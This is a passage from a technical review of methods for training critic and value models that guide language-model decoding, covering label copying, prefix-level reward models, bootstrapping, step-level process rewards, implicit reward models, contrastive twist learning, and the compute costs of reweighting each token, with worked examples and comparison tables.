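Here $f_\theta$ is the critic's predicted probability for the label, and the sum covers the prefixes that end inside the completion. The small model wrote everything that follows these prefixes, so the label is valid for all of them. The sum leaves out prefixes that end before the cut, because a different model may have written the text between them and the cut. During generation, the critic's score is its predicted probability of "correct".

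This takes much less work than labelling every step of a solution, since one response from these models can contain hundreds of line breaks. Wang and colleagues write that they chose cut points with probability proportional to $\sqrt{i}$, where $i$ is the position, to favour early cuts. But that formula favours late cuts and puts only 35% of them in the first half of a solution, so either the formula or the explanation must be wrong.

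Dropping the unsolved problems also makes the critic overestimate the chance of success on hard ones. If every completion of a problem had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 57% chance that all 56 failed. Problems like this that passed the filter would have an average success rate of 2.3% in the training data. Wang and colleagues had good reason to filter out ambiguous and unanswerable problems, but the filter also removes some that are merely difficult.

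The critic is a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a small two-layer network in place of its output layer. Training took five passes over the data and 24 hours on 128 H100 GPUs. Wang and colleagues chose the version of the critic that was most accurate on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. The 2024 AIME is also one of their four test benchmarks, so their results on it may be slightly inflated.

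On a probability problem, the critic gave 0.996 to a clear and correct line of reasoning and 0.009 to one that kept contradicting itself. It did less well on a problem where a toddler moves the first digit of a four-digit number out from under a square root sign. One attempt wrongly put the digit at the end of the number, so its equation was wrong from the start. The critic still gave it 0.337, perhaps because the rest of the reasoning was coherent.

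### A separate model or a head on the generator

Wang and colleagues' critic is a separate language model that reads the text from scratch, so it doesn't need access to the generator's internals. Such a critic may be less accurate with a generator it wasn't trained for. Wang and colleagues found that their critic had a smaller advantage over majority voting with the largest generator they tried, and they suspect that this generator's reasoning differed too much from the critic's training data.

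Most such critics are causal, meaning that the prediction at each position depends only on the text before it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a causal critic that estimates the chance of success at a special marker after each step of a written solution. One pass over a finished solution gives predictions for every prefix, so copying the solution's label to each prefix adds almost no computation. A model that reads in both directions needs a separate pass for each prefix.

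The alternative is to attach a small network, or head, to the generator's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes the next token. The generator produces these vectors anyway, so the critic adds very little computation. But this requires access to the generator's internals, and the head works only with that generator.

*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) tests simple predictors of this kind on a reasoning model, first for ranking candidate tokens by their eventual results and then for choosing tokens during generation. Ranking by the generator's own log-probabilities gave a pairwise accuracy of 54.9, only slightly better than the 50 expected from random guessing, which leaves plenty of room for a critic to improve.

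The head can go on an intermediate layer, as in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), so that scoring a text doesn't require running the layers above it. That method uses labels for individual tokens and also adjusts the layers below the head. With a frozen generator, only the head can be trained.

### Reward models trained only on whole responses

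Good reward models for finished responses already exist, and they can be used to guide decoding without training on prefixes. ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to score every candidate token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed how this can fail in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

These reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one, $y^w$, to the other, $y^l$. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

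$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^w)-r(y^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

which pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. Only the scores of finished responses appear in this loss. Rashid and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the trained model may therefore assign any score at all to a prefix. Their proof writes the score of a response as a sum of scores for its tokens. The training data constrain the sum, but many different sets of token scores give the same sum.

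In their example, the reward model gives every prefix a score of 0 and gives the finished response its correct score. This model fits the preference data perfectly. But adding 0 to every candidate's log-probability changes nothing, so until the last token the decoder generates exactly as it would without a critic. In the divisibility problem, it would still choose "so" 60% of the time, and the solution would already end in 48 by the time the score became informative.

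The theorem shows that the loss permits such a model, but not that training will produce one. A neural network processes partial and complete texts with the same weights, so what it learns about one may carry over to the other. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 dialogue prompts, a reward model's scores for partial responses correlated more strongly with its final scores as the responses grew. Some increase is inevitable, though, because a longer partial response contains more of the text that the final score covers.

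Rashid and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on whole summaries could judge partial ones. They asked two people to choose the more promising of two summaries. Some pairs were complete, and others stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of the text. The model agreed with the people on 80% of the complete pairs but on only 43% to 50% of the partial ones, no better than guessing. The test used only 40 pairs, about ten for each length, and people may also be poor judges of unfinished summaries.

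Wang and colleagues trained a second critic, the same size as their prefix-trained one, on finished responses only. Average accuracy was 42.3% when this second critic chose among blocks and 40.6% when it only weighted votes between finished answers. Search with the prefix-trained critic reached 45.7%. So the second critic learned something about prefixes from whole responses, but less than it would have needed to match the prefix-trained one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the second critic learned from just 122,000 pairs of responses.

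### Training on preferences between prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' solution is to apply label copying to preferences. If people preferred one response to another, the training treats the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response as better than the first $i$ tokens of the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(y^w_{1:i})-r(y^l_{1:i})\big)$$

With unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model, the difference between two prefixes' scores provably corresponds to the probability that a response beginning with the first prefix will be preferred to one beginning with the second, so the scores are not arbitrary. However, this probability describes the responses in the preference dataset, which may differ from what the generator would write. The proof also assumes that score differences can represent all these probabilities, which is impossible if, for example, prefix A usually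 beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues criticise this method with a small example. Three responses in the dataset, including the best possible one, share a prefix, and a single mediocre response starts with a different prefix. The best response beats the mediocre one, but the other two lose to it. The first prefix therefore wins only one comparison in three, and training gives it a lower score than the second. The score depends as much on how often a good continuation appears in the dataset as on how good it is.

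Even with perfect training, the method does not sample from the tilted distribution. For each prefix length $i$, let $\pi_i$ be the generator's distribution over prefixes of that length, tilted by the critic's scores: $\pi_i(y_{1:i})\propto P(y_{1:i})\,e^{\lambda r(y_{1:i})}$, where $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. Theorem 3 in the 2024 paper states that the decoder chooses the next token according to

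$$\pi(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_i(y_{1:i})}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{1:i-1})}$$

Sampling from the tilted distribution over finished responses requires the numerator and denominator to come from that same distribution. Here they come from two different distributions, each with its own target. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch in exchange for a fast method, because the exact calculation is intractable. They also argue that no prefix length is a better choice than another for defining the target. But people judge finished responses, so if the goal is a high reward for those, the full length is a better choice.

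In the earlier example, A always earns 0.5, while B earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. If the preference data came from the generator and always favoured the higher reward, B would win 40% of comparisons and score about 0.41 below A. The decoder would then favour A at any guidance strength, whereas the tilted distribution at a temperature of 0.25 favours B by about three to one. The method can undervalue prefixes that occasionally lead to excellent results because a win counts the same whether the margin is large or small.

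### How much prefix training helps

Rashid and colleagues compared their method, PARGS, with ARGS and Controlled Decoding on summaries of Reddit posts, on dialogue, and on general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. The generators were GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Zephyr 7B. A separate reward model, trained on whole responses, scored 100 outputs per method. The table shows the average rewards, which are comparable only within a column.

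| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS was clearly better than ARGS on summaries, and GPT-4 preferred its output in 73% of comparisons. Its advantage over ARGS on UltraFeedback was smaller but still statistically significant. On dialogue, PARGS was not significantly better than either ARGS or Controlled Decoding. Best-of-10 got much higher rewards than any guided method on dialogue and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 preferred it to PARGS in just over half of those comparisons.

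The gains from prefix training were also smaller when Rashid and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with different generators. PARGS scored 1.56 on summaries and 1.63 on dialogue, compared with 1.46 and 1.41 for ARGS. Each average had a standard error of 0.16 to 0.19, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Controlled Decoding did worse than ARGS in all these tests, even though its critic was trained on the generator's own rollouts, in line with the theory. This is likely in part because copied labels are guaranteed to be right only on average, and a single rollout gives little information about a prefix's value. Preference data may provide a clearer signal when the training set is limited, even if it violates the theory's conditions.

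However, the methods don't always rank in the same order. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ARGS lowered the average reward of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57, although it raised the model's score on a safety test from −6.47 to −3.51. A critic trained on copied labels did better on both, scoring 3.13 on general instructions and 12.99 on safety.

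### Matching the average prediction instead

Hu and colleagues still object to label copying, because it trains every prefix of a response towards the same number. In their tests, critics trained this way gave nearly the same score to all tokens after the first few, which makes them little help in choosing between candidates. They propose training only the average of the critic's predictions over a response to match the reward:

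$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_\theta(y_{1:t})-r(y)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. This raised the rewards for Qwen3-1.7B to 5.53 on general instructions and 16.25 on safety. Llama-3.2-1B improved as well, from −12.43 to −8.52 and from −6.37 to −3.78. Each figure is an average over 100 prompts, and the reward model that graded the outputs was different from the one that supplied the training labels. The new critic also gave lower scores to passages that had been deliberately damaged.

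The theoretical case for this loss is weaker than the results. Suppose a response has two tokens, and success and failure are equally likely after the first. The true values are 0.5 after the first token and either 1 or 0 after the second. These average to 0.75 or 0.25 over the response, which doesn't match the reward of 1 or 0, so the true values have a positive loss. Scores of 0.5 followed by 1.5 or −0.5 have zero loss, as do scores of 0 followed by 2 or 0. The loss therefore doesn't determine the first token's score, much the same weakness that Rashid and colleagues identified in whole-response training.

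In this example, label copying has the correct minimum only if the training data contain enough completions of similar prefixes. Hu and colleagues trained on existing datasets, without new rollouts from the generator, so their copied labels had little chance to average out. Their loss may work better on such data because it lets the scores vary more from token to token. However, larger differences between scores have the same effect as a higher guidance strength, so a fair comparison has to tune the strength separately for each critic.

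## Spreading one final label over many steps

Copied labels are right on average, but each one is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value. If a prefix leads to a correct answer half the time, its label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging eight rollouts from that prefix reduces this to $0.5/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.18. But running eight rollouts at every step of a 20-step solution takes 160 completions. Many are short because they start near the end, but if the steps are equally long, they still add up to as much text as 76 full solutions.

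Label errors within a solution are also correlated. If a solution's only mistake is at step 12, label copying gives that step and the eleven good steps before it the same label, 0. The critic has to learn to tell them apart by comparing many solutions.

The simplest remedy is to label more solutions. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, trained critics on copied labels to guide a search for solutions to grade-school maths problems. When they increased the training set from 17 solutions per problem to 50, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.7% with one search method and from 49.7% to 52.7% with another. These are small gains for almost three times the data, and researchers have looked for ways to get more out of each label.

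### Bootstrapping

A critic can use its own predictions as training targets. The value of a prefix equals the average value one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities for that token. In the divisibility example, the prefix before the choice between "so" and "but" has value 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. A critic with good estimates for the two longer prefixes can calculate this target without new rollouts, whereas copying the final label would give a target of 0 or 1.

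Mudgal and colleagues call their version CD-Q. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(y_{1:t})-\dot v_t\big)^2\Big]$$

$$v_t=\begin{cases}\sum_{z}P(z\mid y_{1:t})\,V_\theta(y_{1:t},z) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is not the end marker}\\ r(y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the end marker}\end{cases}$$

The dot means that training treats the target as a fixed number, so the gradient only moves the prediction towards the target. Only the finished response gets a real label. The sum over $z$ requires the generator's next-token probabilities and a critic score for every token in the vocabulary, but the training responses can come from any source because the target already averages over what the generator would do next.

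Bootstrapping biases the training targets. If the critic wrongly gives "so" a value of 0.4, the target for the prefix before it rises from 0.44 to 0.56, and part of that error passes back to earlier prefixes. Early in training, most predictions are meaningless, and information from the final label moves back one token at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the method to Richard Sutton's 1988 work on temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton found that on a random walk with five states, bootstrapping converged faster and with less data than learning from final results. A reasoning trace can have 10,000 tokens, so errors have to pass through many more steps.

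Sutton's TD(λ) mixes the two kinds of target. For a response of $T$ tokens with a reward only at the end, the target after $t$ tokens is

$$G_t^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}V_\theta(y_{1:t+n})+\lambda^{T-t-1}r(y)$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and is not the guidance strength. At $\lambda=0$, the target is the prediction one token later. This is similar to CD-Q, but it uses the token that actually came next instead of averaging over all possible next tokens. At $\lambda=1$, the target is the copied label. Values in between trade variance against bias, but the balance depends heavily on length. With $\lambda=0.95$ and 100 tokens still to come, the real label has a weight of only 0.6%, so the target is almost entirely bootstrapped from later predictions.

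Mudgal and colleagues compared these extremes in two tests. Bootstrapping gave much less noisy predictions of response length than label copying did. Both losses use the true reward for the finished response, so the extra noise from label copying probably came from the labels on earlier prefixes, which train the same weights.

Bootstrapping made almost no difference on human preferences. Both critics agreed with them about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Another possible cause is that the critics were trained on Reddit conversations, while the reward model was trained on the same kind of dialogue as the test pairs. Both experiments scored finished responses, so they don't show how accurate either critic was on prefixes.

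### More rollouts at each step

A critic can learn from additional completions instead of relying on its own estimates. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this to written solutions, which they divided into steps. They collected about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH (competition problems), and had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each solution eight times from every step. Even at five steps per solution, this would be about 18 million completions.

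Math-Shepherd describes two ways to turn the completions into a label. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, which is an unbiased estimate of the value if the completing model is also the generator. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd trains on hard labels for convenience, since a language model can learn them as two special tokens.

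Hard labels have a bias that grows with the number of rollouts. In the divisibility example, the prefix ending in "so" succeeds 20% of the time. Its chance of getting a hard label of 1 is 59% with four rollouts and 83% with eight. With enough rollouts, every prefix that can still succeed gets a 1, which makes the hard label equivalent to the uninformative best-completion score.

Math-Shepherd reports signs of this in a comparison of its labels with the team's own judgements of 160 steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and became less accurate with more, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human judgements. Both kinds of label produced about equally good critics, but the critics were tested on choosing among finished solutions. Soft labels are safer for a critic that guides the choice of the next word, such as "so" or "but".

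Given 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the resulting critic picked a correct one for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for a critic trained on whole solutions and 39.4% for a majority vote. With a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%. The team also report that step labels use data more efficiently, giving an advantage of about 4 points when both critics learned from 10,000 solutions. However, that total excludes the dozens of completions used to label the steps of each solution. A fair test would give the whole-solution critic an equal number of extra solutions to train on.

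### Step labels from people and judge models

People can also label the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation and automated judging as the main alternatives to rollouts. The best-known human-labeled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Annotators marked each step of machine-written solutions as good, neutral or bad.

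A careful annotator can find the bad step in a single reading, without the randomness of rollouts. However, the annotator would reject "so there are 48 in total" as wrong even though the generator might still correct itself, and would accept a true remark that does nothing to improve the chance of success. A critic trained on these labels therefore predicts whether the reasoning is correct so far, which is a biased estimate of value.

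Human labels are expensive and may not suit a new generator. In Math-Shepherd's tests on MATH, a critic trained on automatic labels did better than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. But the automatic dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models like those being tested, while PRM800K's came from GPT-4. So the result doesn't show that rollouts label a given step better than people do.

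A language model can do the annotator's job more cheaply, or score prefixes during generation without any extra training. Feng and colleagues tested the second option by prompting GPT-3.5 to judge partial solutions, and compared it with a critic they trained from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, search guided by the trained critic solved 64.8% of problems, compared with 21.0% for search guided by GPT-3.5 with the same generator. The gap was smaller on grade-school maths, at 52.5% to 45.8%. A current model would judge such arithmetic far better than GPT-3.5, but it would still have to guess how often a particular generator recovers from its mistakes, which the trained critic learned from examples.

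### Scoring progress instead of position

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

$$A_t=V(y_{1:t})-V(y_{1:t-1})$$

where $t$ now counts steps. In the divisibility example, "so" scores 0.20 − 0.44 = −0.24 and "but" scores +0.36. Adding these scores over a whole solution gives the final label minus the value of the bare prompt, so they divide the label among the steps exactly.

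Subtracting the earlier value doesn't affect a decoder's choice between continuations of one prefix, because the same value is subtracted from each candidate, leaving their order and relative probabilities unchanged. The subtraction matters when a search compares prefixes with different histories, since a high value may reflect good earlier steps rather than the latest one. It also matters in reinforcement learning, where each step needs its own reward.

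Setlur and colleagues measure the change using completions from a second model, the prover, rather than from the generator. The choice of prover matters because one that nearly always recovers, or nearly always fails, will show almost no change at any step.

Noise is a bigger problem for differences between values than for the values themselves. The difference between two independent eight-rollout estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.25 when both values are near 0.5. If the value rises from 0.44 to 1 over a 20-step solution, the average step adds only 0.03. Reducing the noise to that level would take more than 500 rollouts from each prefix, so in practice a trained critic has to smooth the estimates across many similar steps.

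### Critics made from log-probabilities

Another approach builds the division into the critic's architecture. An implicit process reward model starts from a small language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$. The score of a response is a scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to it:

$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}$$

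Training raises the sum of the token scores for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. This requires only the original labelled responses, without rollouts or step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that this gives every step equal credit, regardless of which one caused the result.

The objection is partly right. For a single response, the loss does push all the token scores in the same direction. But the scores can't take arbitrary values, because each model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1. This constraint removes the ambiguity that affected reward models trained only on whole responses. If we average $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ over the completions that the reference model would write, the probabilities of the completions cancel, leaving

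$$\sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:t}\big]$$

The running total is therefore the soft value of the prefix for the reward $r_\theta$. In the earlier example, A always earns 0.5, while B earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. At $\beta=0.25$, a perfectly trained implicit critic scores A at −0.18 and B at 0.10. The token after B adds 0.22 for success or −0.78 for failure. The total for every complete sequence is 0.68 below its true reward, and this constant offset does not affect guidance.

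This result holds only if the totals are right for every possible response, which a limited training set can't guarantee. The average is also over the reference model's completions, so the scores may be misleading for a generator that behaves differently. The same equation implies that the average total on any prompt can't be above zero, even if the reference model always solves the problem. The score can rank responses to one prompt but is a poor estimate of the absolute chance of success.

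*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses such a critic and keeps updating it with new responses from the generator. These updates are less necessary when the generator is frozen.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) drops the reference model. It scores a response by summing a small model's log-probabilities, $\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})$, and training fits this sum to human preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. The decoder adds the small model's log-probabilities to the generator's, so one pass of the small model scores the whole vocabulary. However, without the reference model, the running totals are no longer soft values, and sampling token by token reproduces the tilted distribution only approximately.

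### Learning by contrast

When success is very rare, almost every copied label is a failure, and bootstrapping has nothing useful to pass back. Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on prefixes of good outputs instead. "Twist function" is their name for a critic $\psi_\theta$ that multiplies a prefix's probability. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the loss as

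$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(y_{1:t})\,\|\,\pi_{t,\theta}(y_{1:t})\big),\qquad \pi_{t,\theta}(y_{1:t})\propto P(y_{1:t})\,\psi_\theta(y_{1:t})$$

where $\pi^*$ is the tilted distribution. Training follows the negative gradient:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\psi_\theta(y_{1:t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t,\theta}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\psi_\theta(y_{1:t})\big]\Big)$$

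The first expectation raises the scores of prefixes that come from the tilted distribution, and the second lowers the scores of prefixes that the current critic favours. Once the two sets of prefixes match, the expectations cancel. The critic then equals the average tilt $W$, up to a constant for each prefix length that doesn't affect comparisons between prefixes of equal length.

This is difficult because it requires samples from the tilted distribution, and the critic is needed to produce those. In practice, training uses outputs generated with the current critic, weighted to correct for its errors. If the critic is poor, few of these outputs are good, so a few samples get most of the weight and the gradient becomes noisy.

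Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case. They used a story generator with 33 million parameters, a single opening line, and a reward for toxic content under which rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of the generator's own stories. To address this, they fine-tuned the generator on its guided outputs, then trained a new critic for the new generator, adjusting the reward so that the target distribution stayed the same. The KL divergence from the target to the guided distribution fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round, but only to 7.02 after a second. Because the generator is no longer frozen, the method is closer to a combination of guidance and retraining than to a better way of training the critic.

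### A comparison on the same solutions

Papers on these methods usually use different data and base models, but Jia and colleagues compared several of the methods under equal conditions, starting from the Math-Shepherd solutions and the same two language models. Two of the methods vary earlier ideas. OmegaPRM uses a tree search to decide where to run rollouts and trains on soft labels, while PQM trains the critic to rank the steps within a solution.

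Jia and colleagues also tested their own method, LCA, which needs only final labels. The critic predicts the probability $p_t$ that each prefix already contains an error, and training fits a weighted average of these predictions to the final label:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The idea is that one bad step makes the whole solution wrong, so the most suspicious prefixes should count most. Using only the highest $p_t$ would apply this idea more directly, but the critic then made meaningful predictions only for the complete solution.

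The first two columns of the table show how well each critic found the first error in a solution or recognised that there was none. Each score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The last column shows the percentage of problems solved when the 7-billion-parameter critic chose among 8, 32 or 64 finished solutions, averaged over these three counts and three generators.

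| Critic | Finding errors (3B critic) | Finding errors (7B critic) | Choosing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| LCA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Majority vote (no critic) | – | – | 50.2 |

Math-Shepherd was the worst at finding errors but did better than all except LCA at choosing solutions. This can happen because rollouts measure the chance of eventual success, and a flawed prefix can still have a good chance. Guidance needs an estimate of this chance, so the error-finding scores are only indirect evidence about which critic would guide best. Despite its attractive derivation, the implicit critic was slightly worse than a majority vote at choosing solutions.

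LCA's lead is harder to interpret. Its theoretical guarantee requires a sufficiently small $\alpha$, but Jia and colleagues used $\alpha=1$, a value they chose using one of the four error-finding test sets. Since every $p_t$ is between 0 and 1, the most suspicious prefix then has at most 2.7 times the weight of the least suspicious. This is close to the plain average that Hu and colleagues used for general rewards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that LCA still falls short of critics trained on human step labels, although it came close in a separate test on PRM800K with $\alpha=0.2$.

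### Long reasoning without natural steps

Models trained to reason at length write thousands of tokens of trial and error, and a line break often doesn't mark a step in the argument. Eight rollouts at each of 200 line breaks would take 1,600 completions per response. Correctness labels are also harder to define, because the model can correct a mistake later and still reach the right answer. LCA's main formulation assumes that a flawed prefix stays flawed, and it needs an extension to handle self-correction.

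For this kind of text, the best-supported choice is to sample completions from a few random cut points, as in the Value-Guided Search dataset. This is a compromise between copying the final label to every step and running rollouts at every step. Because the cut points were random, Wang and colleagues didn't need to define a step. In a test with a budget of 256 generations per problem, search with their critic averaged 45.7%, compared with 41.6% for the Math-Shepherd critic and 40.2% for a critic trained on a judge model's step labels, though both were more than four times as large as theirs. A majority vote without a critic reached 39.7%.

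The source of the labels may not be the main reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues trained their critic on long reasoning traces, and they suspect that such text was unlike what the other two critics were trained on. Training all three on the same traces would be a stricter test.

Research on reinforcement learning also favours real final labels over bootstrapping for long text. *VAPO* (2025) recommends $\lambda=1$ for training the critic, because with smaller values the reward fades over a long chain of reasoning. At 10,000 tokens from the end, even $\lambda=0.999$ would give the final label a weight of less than 0.01%. The method also trains the critic on responses from a fixed generator before reinforcement learning begins, as one would when guiding a frozen generator. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against low values of $\lambda$ for language models because they make training depend too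 heavily on the critic's own errors. Both papers use the critic to retrain a generator and not to guide decoding, but the final label's influence on the critic's targets weakens in the same way in either case. Mudgal and colleagues succeeded with bootstrapping on dialogue replies capped at about a thousand tokens, where the label had to propagate through far fewer steps.

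## Reweighting every next token

FUDGE, Controlled Decoding and several other methods consult the critic before every token. Each step works as follows:

1. Take the $k$ next tokens that the generator considers most likely.
2. Append each one to the prefix and have the critic score the result.
3. Add the guidance strength times this score to the token's log-probability.
4. Rescale the results so that the $k$ probabilities sum to 1, and sample a token.

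This is the exponential rule from Controlled Decoding, except that it considers only $k$ candidates. A greedy version picks the token with the highest total from step 3 instead of sampling.

In the divisibility example, suppose the generator has written "There are 30 multiples of 3 and 18 multiples of 5, but". Its three most likely next tokens are "some" (as in "some numbers are multiples of both"), "6" (the correct overlap) and "5" (a miscount). With $k=3$ and a guidance strength of 2, the step looks like this:

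| Next token | Generator's probability | Critic's score | Log-probability + 2 × score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "some" | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.69 + 1.80 = 1.11 | 0.57 |
| "6" | 0.30 | 0.96 | −1.20 + 1.92 = 0.72 | 0.39 |
| "5" | 0.15 | 0.20 | −1.90 + 0.40 = −1.50 | 0.04 |

The miscount becomes much less likely, while the odds between the two good tokens barely change.

Tokens outside the top three had a combined probability of 0.05 and now have none. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow their operators' standing instructions, gives two reasons for this restriction: it saves computation, and it confines the critic to tokens that are already plausible under the generator. But the decoder can't pick a token outside the top $k$, however good it is.

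### The cost of scoring every candidate

Many critics take each candidate token as input, so scoring $k$ candidates requires $k$ passes for every token of output. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduces the computation in each pass by using a causal critic. Later tokens don't change a causal critic's activations for earlier ones, so it can store those activations and process only the new token. For an output of $m$ tokens, the critic processes about $km$ tokens instead of $km^2$.

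Guided generation takes roughly $1+k\rho$ times as much compute as unguided generation, where $k$ is the number of candidate tokens scored at each step and $\rho$ is the ratio of the compute for a critic pass to that for a generator pass. Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Small as the critic. By their calculation, guided generation took 3.4 times as much compute as unguided generation with GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Storing results for $k$ candidates also takes memory, which reduces the number of outputs the hardware can generate at once.

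A large critic adds much more computation. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) guided a 7-billion-parameter generator with a reward model trained from the same network, using ten candidates per step. Each token therefore required eleven passes of a 7-billion-parameter model. With the same computation, best-of-N could generate and score about five complete responses.

The alternative is a critic that scores all the candidates in one pass. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, built a version of RAD that works this way. Its score for token $z$ after prefix $x$ is

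$$s(x,z)=\langle h(x),w\rangle+\langle h(x),W e(z)\rangle$$

Here $h(x)$ is the critic's internal vector for the prefix, $e(z)$ is a fixed vector for the token, and $w$ and $W$ are learned parameters. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the decoder normalizes the probabilities. The second term predicts how the token will change the score. Once the critic has computed $h(x)$, scoring the whole vocabulary takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

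This form can't represent every pattern of scores. If the scores are arranged in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each next token, the table's rank can't exceed the length of $h(x)$. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows. Troshin and colleagues give an example with blocked names, where each of $n$ first names is acceptable with only one of $n$ surnames. That table has rank $n$, so a critic of this form can't reproduce it exactly if $h(x)$ is shorter than $n$, but a critic that takes the surname as input can.

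On RAD's own tasks, avoiding toxic text and controlling sentiment, the limit didn't matter. Troshin and colleagues found that even the original critic's scores formed a low-rank table. A one-pass critic trained to imitate the original matched its balance of toxicity and fluency and did slightly better on sentiment. Training the one-pass critic directly on the labels worked slightly less well, perhaps because the original critic's scores had averaged out conflicting labels for the same short prefix.

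Both tasks are probably easy cases, since a single word often makes a text toxic or positive. Whether "6" is the right next token in a calculation depends much more on what came before. Troshin and colleagues warn against making one-pass critics the default and note that Value Augmented Sampling had found per-candidate critics more accurate. The one-pass design is still used in *SyRuP*, which computes a single vector at each step and scores every candidate from it.

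### What RAD and ARGS achieved

Deng and Raffel trained their toxicity critic on 2 million online comments that people had rated from 0 to 1. They copied each comment's rating to every prefix of that comment, giving later prefixes more weight. Because people wrote the comments, the critic learned to predict how toxic a person's finished comment would be, not how toxic GPT-2's would be.

RAD still worked well. For each prompt, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and an external classifier scored the most toxic one. RAD had the lowest average score of any method compared, including several that retrained the generator. For sentiment, it did about as well as the two best retraining methods, even though those had trained with the same classifier that graded the results. However, errors have little chance to build up over 20 tokens.

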